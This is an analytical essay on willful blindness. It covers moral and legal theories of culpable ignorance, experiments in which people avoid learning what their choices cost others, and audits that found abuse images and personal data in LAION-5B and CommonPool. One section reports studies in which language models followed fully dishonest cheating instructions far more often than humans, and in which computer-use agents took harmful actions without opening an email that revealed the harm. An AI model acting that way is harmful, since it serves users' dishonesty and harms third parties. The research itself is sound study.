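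More generally, let *b* be the payment, *h* the harm, *p* the probability of drugs and *c* the cost of checking. A driver who refuses the check and goes ahead shows that the weight he gives to other people's losses is at most (*b* + *c*/*p*)/*h*, provided this is below *b*/(*ph*), the limit for a driver who can't check. With a $50 check, the limit is 0.11, close to the knowing driver's. With a $500 check, it is 0.2, the same as for the driver who can't check. So it is plausible that choosing not to know is as bad as knowing when the check is cheap, but not when it is expensive.

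The calculation assumes that people want information only because it helps them decide what to do. But the ostrich may refuse a free check because the answer would upset her, even though she would have stopped if someone had told her. Her refusal therefore doesn't prove that she gave other people's interests as little weight as the knowing driver did. This makes her the hardest case for the general claim that choosing not to know is as bad as knowing.

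### The duty to find out

Someone who goes ahead despite a serious suspicion is normally at least reckless. Sarch argues that such a person can be as blameworthy as one who knew, because they committed two wrongs. They breached a duty to inform themselves about the risk, and then they took it.

The duty to investigate is conditional. In an example from *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, a person who suspects that a pair of trainers is stolen has a duty to find out more before buying them, but nobody has a duty to investigate trainers in general. *Knowledge by Any Other Name* describes two wrongs. First, the person foresees a risk in what they plan to do, knows they can investigate it without undue harm, and decides not to. Later, they act recklessly toward that same risk. Sarch thinks it is fair to judge the two wrongs together because both show too little regard for the same people or interests.

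Sarch argues that willful ignorance is only sometimes as culpable as knowledge. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) rejects the broadest version of the equal culpability thesis as overinclusive. Webster, in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, quotes the restricted version from *Criminally Ignorant*, in which a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one only if their ignorance involves a "sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself".

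The restricted thesis doesn't cover the case of Patty, a mother in an earlier article by Sarch. Patty has only recently made peace with her adult son after his years of trouble with the law. He asks her to drive a sealed crate across town. She considers that it might contain something illegal and strongly wants no part in that, but after much agonizing she doesn't ask, because showing mistrust would wreck the relationship. The crate contains drugs. Patty meets the basic definition of willful ignorance because she suspected, could have checked and deliberately didn't. Yet she seems less blameworthy than a mother who knew what she was delivering.

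The restriction handles Patty's case well, but "sufficiently" is vague. Sarch suggests that a breach is worse when checking is easier and when the person consciously decided against it, but offers no formula for calculating total blame. In *Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch excludes motives from the kind of culpability that determines guilt, since criminal law usually ignores them at that stage. Webster replies that courts do consider motives in sentencing, and doubts that a theory of culpability should ignore them. The case for counting motives is even stronger in ordinary moral judgment, because Patty's reason for not asking is a large part of why people sympathize with her.

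Agule objects that adding up wrongs in this way condemns too many people. Suppose Jewell had met the stranger in Ensenada, more than 100 kilometers from the border, and had found no way to learn what was in the car. On the drive he thinks several times that the car very likely contains contraband, and each time he keeps going. Each decision to continue should add to his blame, so Sarch's reasoning would apparently let a court treat him as having known. Agule finds this hard to accept and suspects that Sarch's account misses a closer connection between willful ignorance and knowledge.

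Yaffe's approach may supply that connection. The Ensenada driver accepts the same gamble however often he reconsiders, and he never shows that he would accept a certainty. A driver who turns down a free check does show this, at least if he isn't an ostrich. But Sarch argues in *Ignorance Lost* that Yaffe's view probably relies on adding up wrongs too.

Even if choosing not to know is as blameworthy as knowing, that does not settle what the law should do. Many people think a shooter who misses is as culpable as one who hits, but Husak and Callender point out that no one concludes that courts may convict the shooter who missed of murder under a statute that requires a killing. Husak and Callender think it is just as wrong to convict someone who didn't know under a statute that requires knowledge. Agule suggests an aggravated form of recklessness as a more honest charge, though he could find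 no recklessness version of the drug offense for which Jewell was convicted.

### Which act deserves the blame?

Sarch's two wrongs resemble a structure that the philosopher Holly Smith described in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). Culpable ignorance is ignorance for which a person can fairly be blamed, and willful blindness is only one kind. In Smith's example, a doctor who hasn't kept up with medical journals gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He would have known of the danger if he had read the journals. Smith calls the failure to keep up the "benighting act", because it leaves the doctor in the dark, and the treatment the "unwitting wrongful act".

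The doctor is clearly to blame for not reading the journals. It is less clear that he is to blame for the treatment, since by then he was trying to help the baby and did not know of the danger. *In Defense of Moderation* quotes Smith's statement of the problem, that such a person "cannot be held to blame for his unwitting act" because he fails one of the conditions of culpability. If that is right, a doctor who skipped the same journals for the same reasons but never treated such a baby is just as blameworthy. Some people find this intolerable, while others think it is correct because the two doctors differed only in luck. The paper takes a middle position, that the doctor bears some blame for the treatment too, and tries to reconcile this with the view that blame depends on the attitude a person's act expresses.

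Willfully blind people usually pose less of a problem than the doctor, because they still suspect the truth when they act. A courier who wonders about the suitcase at the border is reckless at that moment, and so is to blame for carrying it across, whatever one thinks of the earlier choice not to look inside. Smith's problem returns if the suspicion fades. Suppose the head of the car company tells everyone never to raise the emissions tests again, forgets about them, and a year later signs a statement that the cars comply with the law. When he signs, he is as unsuspecting as the doctor, so on Smith's view he is to blame only for the earlier order. That order may have been very blameworthy, but he would be no more to blame than a boss who gave the same order and retired before there was anything to sign.

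### Must someone have known that they were doing wrong?

Gideon Rosen, in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003), and Michael Zimmerman, in "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997), take the search for an earlier wrong much further. Ignorance normally excuses, they argue, so a person who acts from ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. They are to blame for that only because of something they did or failed to do earlier, such as not asking a question. But if they didn't realize that failing to ask was wrong, they were acting from ignorance then too, and the same argument applies. The regress stops only at an act the person knew was wrong at the time. Such acts may be rare or hard to identify, in which case much ordinary blame is mistaken.

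These sceptics must excuse some willful blindness, even though it involves a conscious choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes beliefs that a person is consciously considering from those they are merely disposed to consider. A courier who looks at the suitcase, suspects drugs and decides not to open it has the relevant suspicion consciously in mind. But he may know that he is avoiding the truth without knowing that this is wrong, perhaps because he sincerely thinks a client's luggage is none of his business. The sceptic must then excuse him, unless that belief comes from an earlier act that he knew was wrong.

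The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks that people in such positions often don't want to know that they should do better. Wieland (2017) discusses her example of a slaveholder in ancient times who didn't know that slavery is wrong, although she could and should have known. A sceptic can blame the slaveholder if she had doubts and knew that it was wrong to suppress them, but not if she never had doubts, and many people will take that as a reason to reject scepticism. They can say that someone who sees other people suffer and thinks nothing of it shows the attitude that deserves blame, even if she has never knowingly done wrong.

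The sceptical argument also weakens the equal culpability thesis less than it first appears to. A courier who knows about the drugs, but sincerely thinks there is nothing wrong with carrying them, has the same excuse as the willfully blind one. The argument could therefore reduce the blame for both while leaving them equally culpable. It makes them unequal only when one realizes that he is doing wrong and the other doesn't, and either courier could be the one who realizes it.

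So the thesis is true of some willfully blind people and false of others. If the head of the car company would have let the cheating continue even if his advisers had told him about it, and only wanted to be able to deny knowing, he is as blameworthy as a boss who knew. If he couldn't face the truth but would have stopped the sales on hearing it, he is less blameworthy than that boss, but more blameworthy than one who had no way to find out. Patty is less blameworthy than he is in either case.

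## Do people avoid knowledge, and does delegating to machines make it easier?

Yaffe's argument depends on what people reveal when they refuse to check something they could check for free. Economists have given thousands of people that choice, usually in a version of a game from Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007).

### The button nobody has to press

One player chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. A second player, whom she never meets, receives whatever her choice gives him. In the simple version of the game, she sees all the payoffs. A gives him $1 and B gives him $5, so she can make him $4 better off by giving up $1. Among players making this choice, 74 percent took B.

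In the other version, she knows that chance has put her in one of two games, but not which one:

| Her choice | Conflicting interests | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for her, $1 for him | $6 for her, $5 for him |
| B | $5 for her, $5 for him | $5 for her, $1 for him |

Her screen shows her own payoffs but hides his. She can click a button to reveal his at no charge, or choose without looking.

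Suppose she is in the game with conflicting interests. If she clicks, she must either give up a dollar or knowingly cost him four. If she doesn't click, A still pays her a dollar more, and for all she knows it is as likely to help him as to hurt him, since he gets $3 on average from either option. She takes A and he gets $1, but she can tell herself that she might well have been in the other game.

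*Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 percent of the players chose without looking. When the players' interests conflicted, 37 percent took the fair option, B, half the share who did so in the simple version. In that group, everyone who hadn't looked took A, while three-quarters of those who had looked took B.

Luban's ostrich, who would have stopped if she had known, may be fairly common. Only 26 percent of players took the extra dollar when they could see what it cost the other person, but 44 percent of those who could choose whether to find out declined. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 18 percent of players in the second group would have shared the money if told the cost, but passed up a free chance to learn it.

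Some people choose not to know even when ignorance doesn't save them a click or get them paid sooner. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, Larson and Capra (2009) gave players two folders, one that revealed the other person's payoffs and one that didn't. Opening either took the same time and effort, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Still, 53 percent chose not to know, and fair choices fell from 78 percent to 22 percent. Only 27 people made decisions in this experiment, so the exact percentages mean little, but larger studies also find that many people stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 of them and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 percent, avoided the information.

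The share of people who preferred not to know ranged from 16 to 73 percent across studies. In one experiment, it fell sharply when players had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when looking was the default. Some studies, including work with Norwegian participants, found no effect. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* offers a possible reason why an experiment with bribes might differ from one about sharing. In some settings, people may not see taking the largest bribe as a serious wrong, so they have less need for an excuse.

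The game also involves less suspicion than American law requires. A player who doesn't click has an even chance of harming someone, like Husak and Callender's two tourists, which is probably too low to satisfy *Global-Tech*. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information more when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone. So fewer players might stay ignorant if they thought harm was very likely.

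### Excuse or inattention?

The main synthesis of this research is *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 22 studies in which 6,531 participants made 33,603 decisions. Forty percent avoided information they could easily have had about the consequences of their choices. When people could avoid this information, 39 percent of choices were generous, compared with 55 percent when everyone was told the consequences, a difference of 15.6 percentage points before rounding.

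Players may also fail to click because they are bored or confused, which has little to do with willful blindness. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, team members Linh Vu and Margarita Leib explain how they tried to separate the motives. They compared people who chose to look with people who received the information without asking. If players skipped the button only out of laziness or confusion, those who clicked should be no more generous than those who were simply given the information. But they were seven percentage points more likely to make the generous choice. Vu and Leib conclude that at least some of the people who didn't look wanted an excuse.

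This test is weaker evidence that players want an excuse than it seems, because a player who would take the extra dollar whatever the button revealed has no reason to click it. If many such players skip it, those who click will be more generous on average, even if nobody wanted an excuse. These selfish players can't explain why generosity fell, because they would have taken the money in both versions. Inattention can explain it, since players who haven't looked have an obvious reason to pick the option that pays them more.

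Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, observed the same 878 people making several decisions. In one setting, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities and had to weigh fairness against the total amount given. In a third, one option was better for the charities, with no trade-off. A wish to be selfish with a clear conscience could explain ignorance only in the first setting, where 22.5 percent stayed ignorant. Yet 20.4 percent also stayed ignorant in the second setting, and 13.5 percent in the third.

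When participants' own money was at stake, a third of the ignorant choices came from people who ignored the information in every setting, which looks like inattention. Another 19 percent came from people who ignored it whenever they faced a trade-off, and 41 percent from people who ignored it only when they stood to gain. About half of that last group, accounting for 21 percent of the ignorant choices, had shared the money when they could see the payoffs but kept it when they could avoid looking. Tho Pesch and colleagues treat only this 21 percent as consistent with excuse-seeking.

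That count may be too strict for the moral question. It leaves out people who looked away only when they stood to gain but were selfish either way. Some of them may have been indifferent, but others may resemble Luban's fox, who would have gone ahead regardless and still wanted deniability. Perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of ignorant choices in this sample, then, resemble the behaviour the willful blindness doctrine targets. The range is rough because the researchers inferred motives from patterns of choice, and less generous participants were more likely to drop out. Even so, it means that a company's failure to look is poor evidence of its motive without some sign of what it stood to lose by looking.

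### Letting the machine cheat

People can also distance themselves from wrongdoing by delegating work without specifying how to do it. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied delegation to machines in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, participants saw the result of a die roll, and higher reported numbers earned them more money. Some reported the number themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report it.

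| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for it to learn from | About half |
| By setting a goal for it | 12–16% |

Suppose the die shows a two. A participant who writes rules has to spell out the lie by telling the machine to report a two as a higher number. If she instead chooses examples, she can select the lie without writing it, by picking the records of an earlier player who always reported a six. If she sets a goal, she only has to move a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit". Profit is an acceptable thing to ask for, and the machine makes false reports because they increase it. Her payment depends on what the machine reports, not on how she phrased the request, so she profits from the lie without having asked for it.

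The more room the instructions left for interpretation, the more people cheated, and between a third and a half of those who set a goal cheated as much as they could. Some participants, though, may not have realized that a machine told to maximize profit would misreport a die roll.

This resembles willful blindness but isn't quite the same. The *Model Penal Code* rule on high probability covers existing facts, and the false report doesn't exist yet when the participant sets the goal. She also hasn't turned down a chance to check. If she expects the machine to lie, it is more accurate to say that she has arranged a lie she can deny. She would be willfully blind if she later suspected that the reports were false and chose not to read them. The experiments measured what people told the machine to do, not whether they checked what it had done.

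A person asked to cheat on someone else's behalf may refuse. When Köbis and colleagues gave human agents fully dishonest instructions in the die game, 42 percent complied, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In a tax evasion game, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own prompt, which doesn't protect against a user who hopes the machine will cheat.

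Those models are now old, and a newer test found a different weakness. *SEAM (2026)* tested agents that operate a computer by reading its screens and clicking. They refused when the user stated the harm, but did the same harm when the evidence for it appeared only on screen. In some runs, the decisive fact was in an email that the agent didn't need to open for its task. Agents opened the email in at most 6 percent of these runs and took the harmful action in more than 90 percent. They stopped in eight of the nine runs where they opened it. An agent that suspects nothing isn't willfully blind, but its user might be. A user who suspects a problem and wants the task done anyway is more likely to get it done by not mentioning the problem.

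People hand over decisions they could make themselves. In the games studied in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated at least 20 percent of decisions to a language model, and more than half of the decisions about whether to trust another player. According to the paper, delegating can be a way to avoid blame for selfishness. But participants who delegated also didn't have to write a justification, so laziness could explain some of the delegation.

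Delegation may work differently in an ordinary job. *When AI works, employees worry* (2026) argues that employees who give a task to an AI system often remain accountable for the result, so they keep worrying about what it may have missed. If so, delegating should make people less curious mainly when nobody will hold them responsible for what the machine did.

### People who are supposed to supervise AI

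In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers for a real American lender. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they allocated an interest-free $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated low risk and the other high risk. They could look at the ratings, and many could also ask for an explanation. About 80 percent looked at the ratings, but only about 45 percent of those offered an explanation wanted one.

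When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they were more eager to see the rating and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race or gender. In a condition that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants with neutral pay. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap almost disappeared. Laziness doesn't easily explain this, because reading an explanation takes as much effort whether or not it mentions race. Participants also had a financial reason to avoid the explanations, because those who learned that the AI penalized women or non-white borrowers were more likely to overrule it, which could cost them their bonus.

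Yet the bonus explains only a small part of the avoidance, since more than half of participants declined an explanation overall. In a second experiment, Chan found that people often don't recognize when an explanation would be useful. When participants received extra information that made an explanation more valuable, the amount they would pay for one fell by 25.6 percent. It rose only when Chan walked them through the reasoning. Some supervisors who never ask why a system made a decision may not see what they would gain by asking.

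Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals who had little money at stake, no lawyer advising them and no regulator to answer to. A company may gain far more from ignorance, but it may also face fines, and its emails may become evidence. It can also divide its work so that the employee who suspects a problem isn't the one who could check. The laboratory percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often companies avoid knowledge.

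Evidence from organisations is thinner. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts about AI in hospitals. Nearly all knew that models get worse as patients, equipment and medical practice change, but none described a well-resourced system for monitoring this. One recalled a hospital laboratory system, apparently not an AI model, that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice. A legal expert predicted that a model that works at a large academic hospital would fail at a small community centre in Idaho without anyone noticing.

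Owens and colleagues call this strategic ignorance, partly because hospitals aren't always liable for harms they say they never knew about. Hospitals do have an incentive not to know, but the interviews also support less sinister explanations. Hospital IT departments were too busy keeping old software running, junior engineers left once they had learned the job, and a machine learning researcher said monitoring wasn't the researcher's role. One informaticist said people know very well about the bias in these models but don't want to be "left behind". The interviewees describe haste and neglect more clearly than they describe anyone cancelling a check for fear of the result. Posner's exception for people whose duties require them to know would also apply to few of these staff, because most hospitals had never made monitoring anyone's job.

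## What have audits of training data found, and what did the builders suspect?

There is better evidence about public datasets than about hospitals. Anyone with the skills can audit a public dataset, which means systematically inspecting what it contains and where it came from. People who build public datasets also tend to work in the open, so their papers and chat messages show some of what they suspected at the time. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, is one of the best-documented examples.

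LAION-5B is a table with 5.85 billion rows, each holding a link to an image on the web, its caption and a few scores that software assigned. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they took about 50 billion images from Common Crawl, used OpenAI's CLIP model to measure how well each image fitted its caption, and dropped the worst-fitting 90 percent. LAION published only the table, so anyone training a model on the images has to download them from the original sites.

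### Searching for images that nobody may view

Possessing or viewing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in the US even for most researchers, so David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had to search the dataset without seeing what he found. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined four techniques, which he described step by step in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

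Thiel began in September 2023, after a tip about suspicious entries. The first sample he checked contained no known abuse images. He then selected the images that LAION had scored as most likely to be "unsafe", which mostly meant pornographic, along with some whose captions contained suspicious keywords. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetched the images, which Thiel's team never downloaded, and compared their fingerprints with those of known abuse images. These fingerprints are perceptual, so they still match after an image is resized or slightly edited.

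He had to be selective because the service accepted only about five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken about 37 years.

Thiel sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, and they removed the false alarms. He then searched for images similar to the confirmed ones. CLIP represents each picture as a list of numbers, and pictures of similar subjects have similar lists, so he looked for the lists closest to those of the confirmed images. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. To find images that nobody had catalogued, he used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian Centre. He also compared exact fingerprints in LAION's table with a list from the National Center for Missing and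 Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the US.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The other 2,218 were not confirmed but may still be abuse material. The validated items are about one in every 5.8 million links.

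The true number was almost certainly higher. About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked were dead, though they may have worked when companies downloaded the images for training. PhotoDNA recognizes only catalogued images, and the lists are incomplete. The search also depended on LAION's "unsafe" score, so it could easily miss an abuse image that LAION's software had rated harmless. Thiel told Hendrix that the problem was at least 30 percent bigger than he had measured, and that his gut feeling was two to five times. The higher estimate is a guess, but the main flaws in his method would make it miss images, and the Canadian Centre's checks guard against false matches in the validated figure.

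### What people knew before 2023

LAION's previous dataset, LAION-400M, came out in 2021 with 414 million image-caption pairs. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited it within weeks in *Multimodal datasets*. They typed ordinary words such as "Aunty", "Nigerian" and "big" into LAION's public search page and got pornography, including depictions of rape.

The search software might have been at fault for ranking such images first, so they also downloaded the links and captions for the whole dataset. They picked the rows whose captions contained one of three words and counted how many also had a sexually explicit term in the caption or link. They then compared the result with LAION's own label, which rated each image "unlikely" to be unsafe for work, "unsure" or unsafe.

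| Word in caption | Rows | Share with an explicit term | Share of those that LAION labelled "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |

LAION had announced that less than 1 percent of the dataset was unsafe for work. Three hand-picked words are too few to refute a figure for the whole dataset, and the list of explicit terms included "hot" and "adult", which also appear in innocent captions. Still, the gap is so wide that no one should have relied on LAION's labels without checking them. Birhane and colleagues reported no count of abuse images, but they gave LAION reason to think that a lot of pornography from unvetted sites had passed its filter, which made it more likely that some of the people pictured were children.

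According to 404 Media, a researcher asked on LAION's public Discord server in 2021 how the group dealt with illegal data. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that he guessed distributing a link to an illegal image could be illegal. He added that they had tried to remove such things, "but there's no guarantee all of them are out".

In the paper that introduced LAION-5B a year later, Schuhmann and colleagues were just as frank about the filters. They called automated filtering "far from perfect" and wrote that harmful images were likely to get through. They said they had improved their labels because of the audit by Birhane and colleagues. But they chose to label most offensive images instead of removing them, so that researchers could study them, and tried to remove only illegal ones. They strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research.

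In August 2022, someone alerted Hugging Face, the company that hosted the dataset, to an entry that seemed to describe paedophilia. Seven months later, a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead but they had removed it anyway because of the caption. Developers were flagging some of the images in online forums from April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). But Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy searching for CSAM without finding any. Before Thiel's audit, LAION had heard rumours and received at least one specific report, but nobody had published a confirmed case.

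Google had access to the same warnings and acted on them. In May 2022, its researchers described Imagen, a text-to-image model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M and 460 million from internal datasets. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) write in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that a recent audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the LAION data, and that this informed their judgment that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

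The Imagen paper cites Birhane and colleagues for that audit, though Google is often credited with it, including in a passage from Thiel's report quoted by 404 Media. Google's team ran its own small tests on the finished model and found a bias toward lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes. The audit was one of several reasons the team didn't release the model, along with worries about harassment and misinformation. The paper doesn't mention CSAM. Google acted on what outsiders had found, but only after training on the data, and it didn't then search for anything worse.

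### Was LAION willfully blind?

To be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, LAION would need to have believed it highly probable that the dataset linked to abuse images, and to have deliberately avoided confirming it. 404 Media noted in 2023 that there was no precedent for who is responsible when a scraping tool gathers illegal images. An American court might never consider the question, because LAION is a German organisation that distributed links rather than pictures, but the test is still useful for sorting the evidence.

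There is some evidence that LAION suspected its dataset contained abuse images. Vencu's message shows that he considered this a real possibility, but people also say "no guarantee" about risks they think are small. The dataset's size strengthens the case, because even at the low rate Thiel validated, 1.7 links in ten million, anyone at LAION who had calculated the expected number would have been nearly certain that the dataset included some abuse images. The published messages don't show whether anyone made this calculation.

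LAION had more reason to suspect the entry that the user reported in August 2022. The report concerned one identifiable item, like the package leaking white powder in Judge Kozinski's example. Seven months is a long time to leave such a report unanswered, but it isn't clear how much of the delay was LAION's and how much was Hugging Face's. The link was dead by the time the engineer replied.

The evidence that LAION avoided learning the truth is much weaker, because it did try to filter out illegal images by having CLIP compare each picture with a list of unwanted keywords. Thiel thinks some of the keywords made little sense, such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model was never trained to recognize. He told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child-safety organisation, it could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset. That is a serious criticism of LAION's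 competence, but it doesn't show that LAION avoided looking for the images.

LAION also made its work easier to check by publishing the table, the code and a search page, and it asked users to report anything it had missed. Thiel's audit relied on LAION's own "unsafe" scores. People who want to be able to deny knowing what is in their data have little reason to help others search it. In *Global-Tech*, by contrast, John Sham didn't tell his lawyer about the copied fryer.

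LAION (2024) says that it computed exact fingerprints for the images in LAION-5B in March 2023. It did so because of research on dataset poisoning, in which an attacker replaces the picture behind a link with a harmful one. LAION later used the same fingerprints to find links to abuse images. So nine months before Thiel published his report, LAION already had the fingerprints it needed for hash matching and lacked only the lists of known abuse images.

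A prosecutor could compare this with the *Chogsom* case, in which the defendant checked carefully in one part of his business but not in another. But child-protection organisations control the lists, so LAION could not simply have downloaded them. By December 2023 it was working with one of these organisations, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. The case against LAION would look much stronger if an engineer had proposed checking against the lists and a manager had refused, but no such exchange has become public.

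Fortune (2023) published a more charitable explanation, that "AI enthusiasts" without much experience of safety measures had built the dataset. Two experts who spoke to 404 Media criticized the industry in general more harshly. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University said that companies "just don't want to know", though he added that they had also lost control of their data. Bryce Westlake, who studies forensic science, thought companies kept quiet because they had no solution and would have to act if they drew attention to the problem. His explanation fits the research on why people avoid information that creates obligations. Neither expert offered evidence about what anyone at LAION wanted.

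On the public evidence, LAION looks negligent and possibly reckless, but not willfully blind. Its staff knew that the filter was imperfect and released the dataset anyway. That was reckless if the benefits to open research did not justify the risk. LAION's defense is weaker because a better check existed and LAION had not asked the people who ran that check.

### LAION's reply and the cleaned dataset

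LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. LAION (2023) defended its "rigorous filters", declared zero tolerance for illegal content and pointed out that it had distributed links and no images. The last point may affect whether LAION possessed anything illegal, but not what it suspected. LAION also invited the Stanford researchers to help improve the filters.

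LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied about 3,100 more. LAION compared these with the fingerprints it had computed in 2023, which meant nobody there had to open a link. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outsiders had validated for Thiel.

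LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes claims of many thousands of links. The figure is an upper bound only for material LAION's partners had catalogued by July 2024. LAION also used exact fingerprints, so the comparison would miss a resized copy of a known image unless the partners had also listed that copy or its link. Thiel estimated two to five times as many, but his estimate covered images that nobody had catalogued. LAION is probably right that many of the 2,236 links were dead by then, and Thiel may still be right that his audit missed a lot.

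LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION before the study came out. The complaint is fair, since LAION could have withdrawn the links sooner if Thiel had told it. But LAION's account also supports Thiel's main criticism. LAION concedes that current filters can't guarantee protection against CSAM, and it recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web get lists of known images from expert organisations.

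### The companies that trained on the data

Companies that used LAION-5B could read its builders' warnings. Stability AI, which had funded the dataset's development, trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel told Hendrix that the first Stable Diffusion models used a broad cross-section of the data, including images with high "unsafe" scores, and that most of the abuse images he found had scores above 90 percent. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset, and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5.

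A developer could have used the scores to remove most of the abuse images Thiel later found, without looking at them or losing much other data. For the stricter version of Re-LAION-5B, LAION removed almost everything that scored above 0.45, which was about 3 percent of the dataset. Most of the abuse images Thiel detected scored above 0.95, and he gave LAION separate fingerprints for only 92 that scored lower.

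The willful blindness doctrine treats learning the truth and preventing the harm together, but this kind of filtering separates them. A developer who discards every image with a high score acts responsibly without ever finding out whether any of them were illegal. One who keeps them despite the warnings may be reckless, but has not necessarily avoided investigating. Showing willful blindness would require evidence that someone strongly suspected there were illegal images and decided not to check, such as an instruction to leave the scores out of a review. There is no public evidence of this for the companies that used LAION-5B.

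Outsiders can't make even this limited assessment of most other developers. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) contrasts the Imagen paper with the one on BASIC, an image model trained on 6.6 billion unpublished pairs. The BASIC paper is 47 pages long and was revised three times, but it doesn't address dataset audits. The team may have checked the data without writing about it, but outsiders can't tell. Thiel suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees. Auditors can study only the builders who give them access, so the published audits probably miss the developers who have done the most to avoid scrutiny.

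### Résumés, passports and faces

In April 2023, the builders of DataComp CommonPool released this collection of 12.8 billion links and captions as a follow-up to LAION-5B. They stated in its documentation that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, which is almost the same wording that American law uses for the suspicion required to prove willful blindness.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, tested whether the builders were right. They downloaded a random 0.1 percent of the collection, or 12.8 million entries. They used software to extract text from the pictures, then searched this text and the captions for names, identity numbers and keywords. The software made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for bank account numbers, so they checked the flagged items by hand before counting them. They found credit cards, driving licences,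 social security numbers and passports, including a child's.

Their search for résumés shows how much work such a count takes. A keyword search returned 3,770 images, of which 3,634 were still online. Removing illegible documents and obvious fakes left 805. The team then looked for a public profile or news story that shared at least three details with each résumé, such as a job title or graduation year, and confirmed that 168 belonged to real people. Some of the résumés disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the applicants' children. From this sample, they estimate that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of real people. The estimate is conservative, because many real people have no public profile to match.

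CommonPool's builders tried to protect people's privacy by blurring faces automatically. In their tests, their free face detector found about 91 percent of faces, compared with 94 percent for Amazon's commercial one, so they knew it would miss roughly one face in eleven. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million faces across the collection. In one group of 139 pictures that showed a face and gave the person's full name along with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, 20 had no blurring.

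The builders clearly suspected that the data was sensitive, but they don't appear to have avoided finding out whether it was. They measured their tool's error rate, published it and warned users. If they did something wrong, it was releasing the data despite what they knew. They could argue that they intended it for research, but the licence they chose also permits commercial use, which weakens that defense. People had downloaded DataComp's datasets more than two million times by the time of the audit.

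LAION's response to a similar problem was less careful. Hong and colleagues recount that someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. A LAION author replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, since LAION did not host them. By then LAION had actual knowledge of the records, so the issue was no longer willful blindness but who had to act.

### Nude pictures and missing licences

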